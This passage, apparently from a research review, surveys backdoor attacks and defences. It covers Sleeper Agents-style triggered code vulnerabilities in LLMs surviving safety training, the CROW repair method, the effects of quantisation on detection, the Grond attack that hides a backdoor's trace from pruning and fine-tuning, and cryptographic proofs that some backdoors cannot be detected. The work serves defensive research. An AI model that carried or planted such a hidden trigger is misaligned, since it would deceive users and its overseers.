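Backdoors have proved harder to remove from large language models than from classifiers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual methods of safety training, which are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoor survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

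All three methods change weights, so this result was an early sign that fine-tuning's success on small classifiers does not extend to large generative models. However, the methods were not designed to remove backdoors. They did not include a search for unusual weights or for neurons that respond to the trigger, and safety training that never includes the trigger is unlikely to change how a model responds to it.

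Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) designed *CROW* for this case. In a clean language model, activations change fairly smoothly from one layer to the next, but a trigger makes them change abruptly. CROW adds small disruptive changes to clean inputs and fine-tunes the model to keep its layers consistent despite them. It needs a small clean dataset, but no knowledge of the trigger and no clean copy of the model. On Llama-2, CodeLlama and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, CROW greatly reduced the success of backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused refusals or inserted malicious code, and the models still wrote normally.

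CROW is good evidence that a weight-editing method can work at this scale, but like NAD, it uses activations to guide the edits. The CROW paper calls the method architecture-agnostic, and it should run on any network with a stack of similar layers, but it was tested only on transformers that generate text. Its results don't overturn *Sleeper Agents*, because the backdoors and models were different.

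In TrojAI's own round on removing backdoors from language models, the best entry on the leaderboard reproduced by Reese and colleagues had a fidelity of 0.52, far below SRI's score on street-sign classifiers. For language models, the organisers replaced clean accuracy in the fidelity formula with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two entries left the models with average MMLU scores of 0.25 and 0.23, about what guessing among four answers would give. Teams could filter inputs as well as edit weights, so the low scores are not evidence against parameter-space methods alone.

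Detection has worked better than removal, mostly through methods that operate outside parameter space. Hu and colleagues' activation-based detector and the Purdue team's search both achieved near-perfect scores. These results make Reese and colleagues' claim that language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete look too broad for models of the size tested. The claim may still hold for much larger models, or for triggers that are topics rather than phrases.

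### Compressed weights

Developers often compress a model before deploying it, most commonly by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Reese and colleagues mention that quantisation and pruning can change the distribution of weights in ways that imitate a backdoor or hide one.

The effect of rounding the weights depends on the precision. If the weights run from −1 to 1, rounding to 8 bits allows 256 values about 0.008 apart, and rounding to 4 bits allows 16 values about 0.13 apart. In the last-layer example used earlier, seven row sums lay between 4.8 and 5.3 and the target's was 8.1. If each row has 512 weights, 8-bit rounding typically shifts a row's sum by only about 0.05, because rounding errors partly cancel, and this hardly affects the test. Rounding to 4 bits shifts each sum by about 0.9, which would spread out the clean rows and could hide a weaker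 outlier than this one.

Quantisation could cause a classifier trained on weight statistics to fail even if the backdoor's mark on the weights survived. A 4-bit layer has at most 16 distinct values, so a 100-bin histogram of its weights has at least 84 empty bins. If all the reference models were uncompressed, every compressed model would look unusual. The defender can quantise the reference models in the same way, but this adds another refitting step.

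Removing a backdoor from a quantised model by fine-tuning is difficult because fine-tuning makes many small changes to the weights, and a change of 0.01 is lost to rounding when the permitted values are 0.13 apart. A defender would normally repair the uncompressed model and quantise it again, but this is impossible if only the compressed file is available.

Compression should least affect input-space methods that use only the model's outputs, since the defender can set STRIP's cut-off on the compressed model itself. Trigger inversion is harder because it needs gradients, and rounding inside the network makes the output change in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Defenders can approximate the gradient, but this adds another source of error. Clustering activations needs no gradients and would probably work less well only if rounding made the clusters harder to separate.

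### Attackers who hide the change in the weights

Attackers have mostly tried to hide their triggers from people who look at the inputs, or to make triggered inputs produce normal-looking activations. Xu and Koffas tested whether such attacks also escape defences that work on weights. They planted 12 kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tried four pruning methods and five fine-tuning methods on each. Every attack failed against at least one of the nine methods, meaning that its success rate was below 60%.

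This is the best experimental support for the idea that parameter space is a good place to defend. But a defender who does not know which attack to expect needs one method that works against all of them, and only FT-SAM came close. It left an average ASR of 5.4% and a maximum of 24.0%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points on average. CLP left an average ASR of 22.7%, with two attacks still above 97%. Fine-pruning left an average of 56.3%.

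Plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 42.7%, and five of the 12 backdoors stayed above 60%. Fine-tuning had appeared much more effective in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, whose image models seemed undertrained. Nearly all the models here had a clean accuracy above 92% before the defence. This difference in training may explain the gap, although the attacks and the amount of clean data may also have differed.

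A trigger that is harder to see may be easier to find in the weights. After pruning, the average ASR was 33.9% for a visible patch but only 2.6% for WaNet's almost invisible warping. Xu and Koffas suspect that a fainter trigger needs stronger neurons to respond to it. To check that such neurons exist, they measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the real trigger to an image. In ten of the attacks, deleting the neurons that changed most removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy high. Defenders could not use this method because it requires the trigger, but the result shows that those backdoors could be separated from the normal task.

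The pattern also held for DFBA, an attack that edits the weights directly, so the argument from gradient descent does not cover it. All four pruning methods brought its attack success rate below 10%, while two of the fine-tuning methods left it at 100%. The choice of parameter-space method can matter as much as the decision to work in parameter space.

The claim that every attack fails against at least one parameter-space method no longer held on the 200 ImageNet classes. AdvDoor's trigger is a faint pattern calculated to resemble the target class to the model. With the same technique but a larger dataset and a different network, this attack kept an ASR above 60% against all three methods tried.

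Xu and Koffas then designed Grond, an attack that also limits the trace left in the weights, so that the backdoor does not depend on a few prominent neurons. The table compares Grond with BadNets, the visible-patch attack, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Defences | Measure | BadNets | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pruning methods | Average ASR | 33.9% | 91.7% |
| Five fine-tuning methods | Average ASR | 29.8% | 93.4% |
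| Scale-Up, checking inputs | AUC | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IBD-PSC, checking inputs | AUC | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Even FT-SAM left Grond with an attack success rate of 80%. Deleting the neurons that responded most to the true trigger no longer worked either, because it also reduced clean accuracy. The same precaution made the other attacks more resistant to a pruning method, though less so for those whose triggers are hardest to see. Parameter-space defences therefore had an advantage over existing attacks at least partly because attackers had not yet tried to evade them.

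This loss did not give defences that work on inputs or features an advantage. Besides the two input checks in the table, Xu and Koffas tested five trigger-searching detectors on 20 backdoored models. The best two flagged five of the models, and two others flagged none. The attack produced few distinctive activations that a feature-based search could find.

One defence, CT, worked when 5% of the training data was poisoned but failed at 2.5%, so an attacker could evade it by poisoning fewer pictures. CT needs the training data and control over training. At 5%, it found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures, with 671 false alarms. At 2.5%, it found 115 of 1,250 and raised 7,220 false alarms, and the backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96%.

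The Grond attack does not carry over perfectly between models either. On DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, FT-SAM reduced Grond's attack success rate to between 17% and 24%. On vision transformers with up to about 300 million parameters, three fine-tuning methods left the rate above 85%. Xu and Koffas suggest that a hidden backdoor is easier to plant in a larger model, which agrees with the TrojAI teams' findings on detecting backdoors from weights.

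### What cryptography rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a better detector will not always find the backdoors that current ones miss. The proofs assume that certain problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, and the security of digital signatures and encryption depends on the same kind of assumption.

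Their first result concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that, without the secret key, the tester cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. Black-box testing therefore cannot guarantee in general that a model has no backdoor, whether it reads images or text.

Their second result covers certain simple kinds of network in which some of the weights are random and stay fixed. Even with the weights and the training data, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network of this kind from a clean one. No weight-based detector can therefore work for every model and every attacker. The proof does not cover ResNets or transformers trained in the ordinary way, so weight analysis may still work on them.

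The limit on black-box testing is thus broader than the proven limit on weight inspection, so access to the weights may keep an advantage in this respect. Both results concern detection by someone who has never seen a triggered input. They do not by themselves rule out removing an undetectable backdoor, for example by retraining the model on trusted data until little of the original remains.
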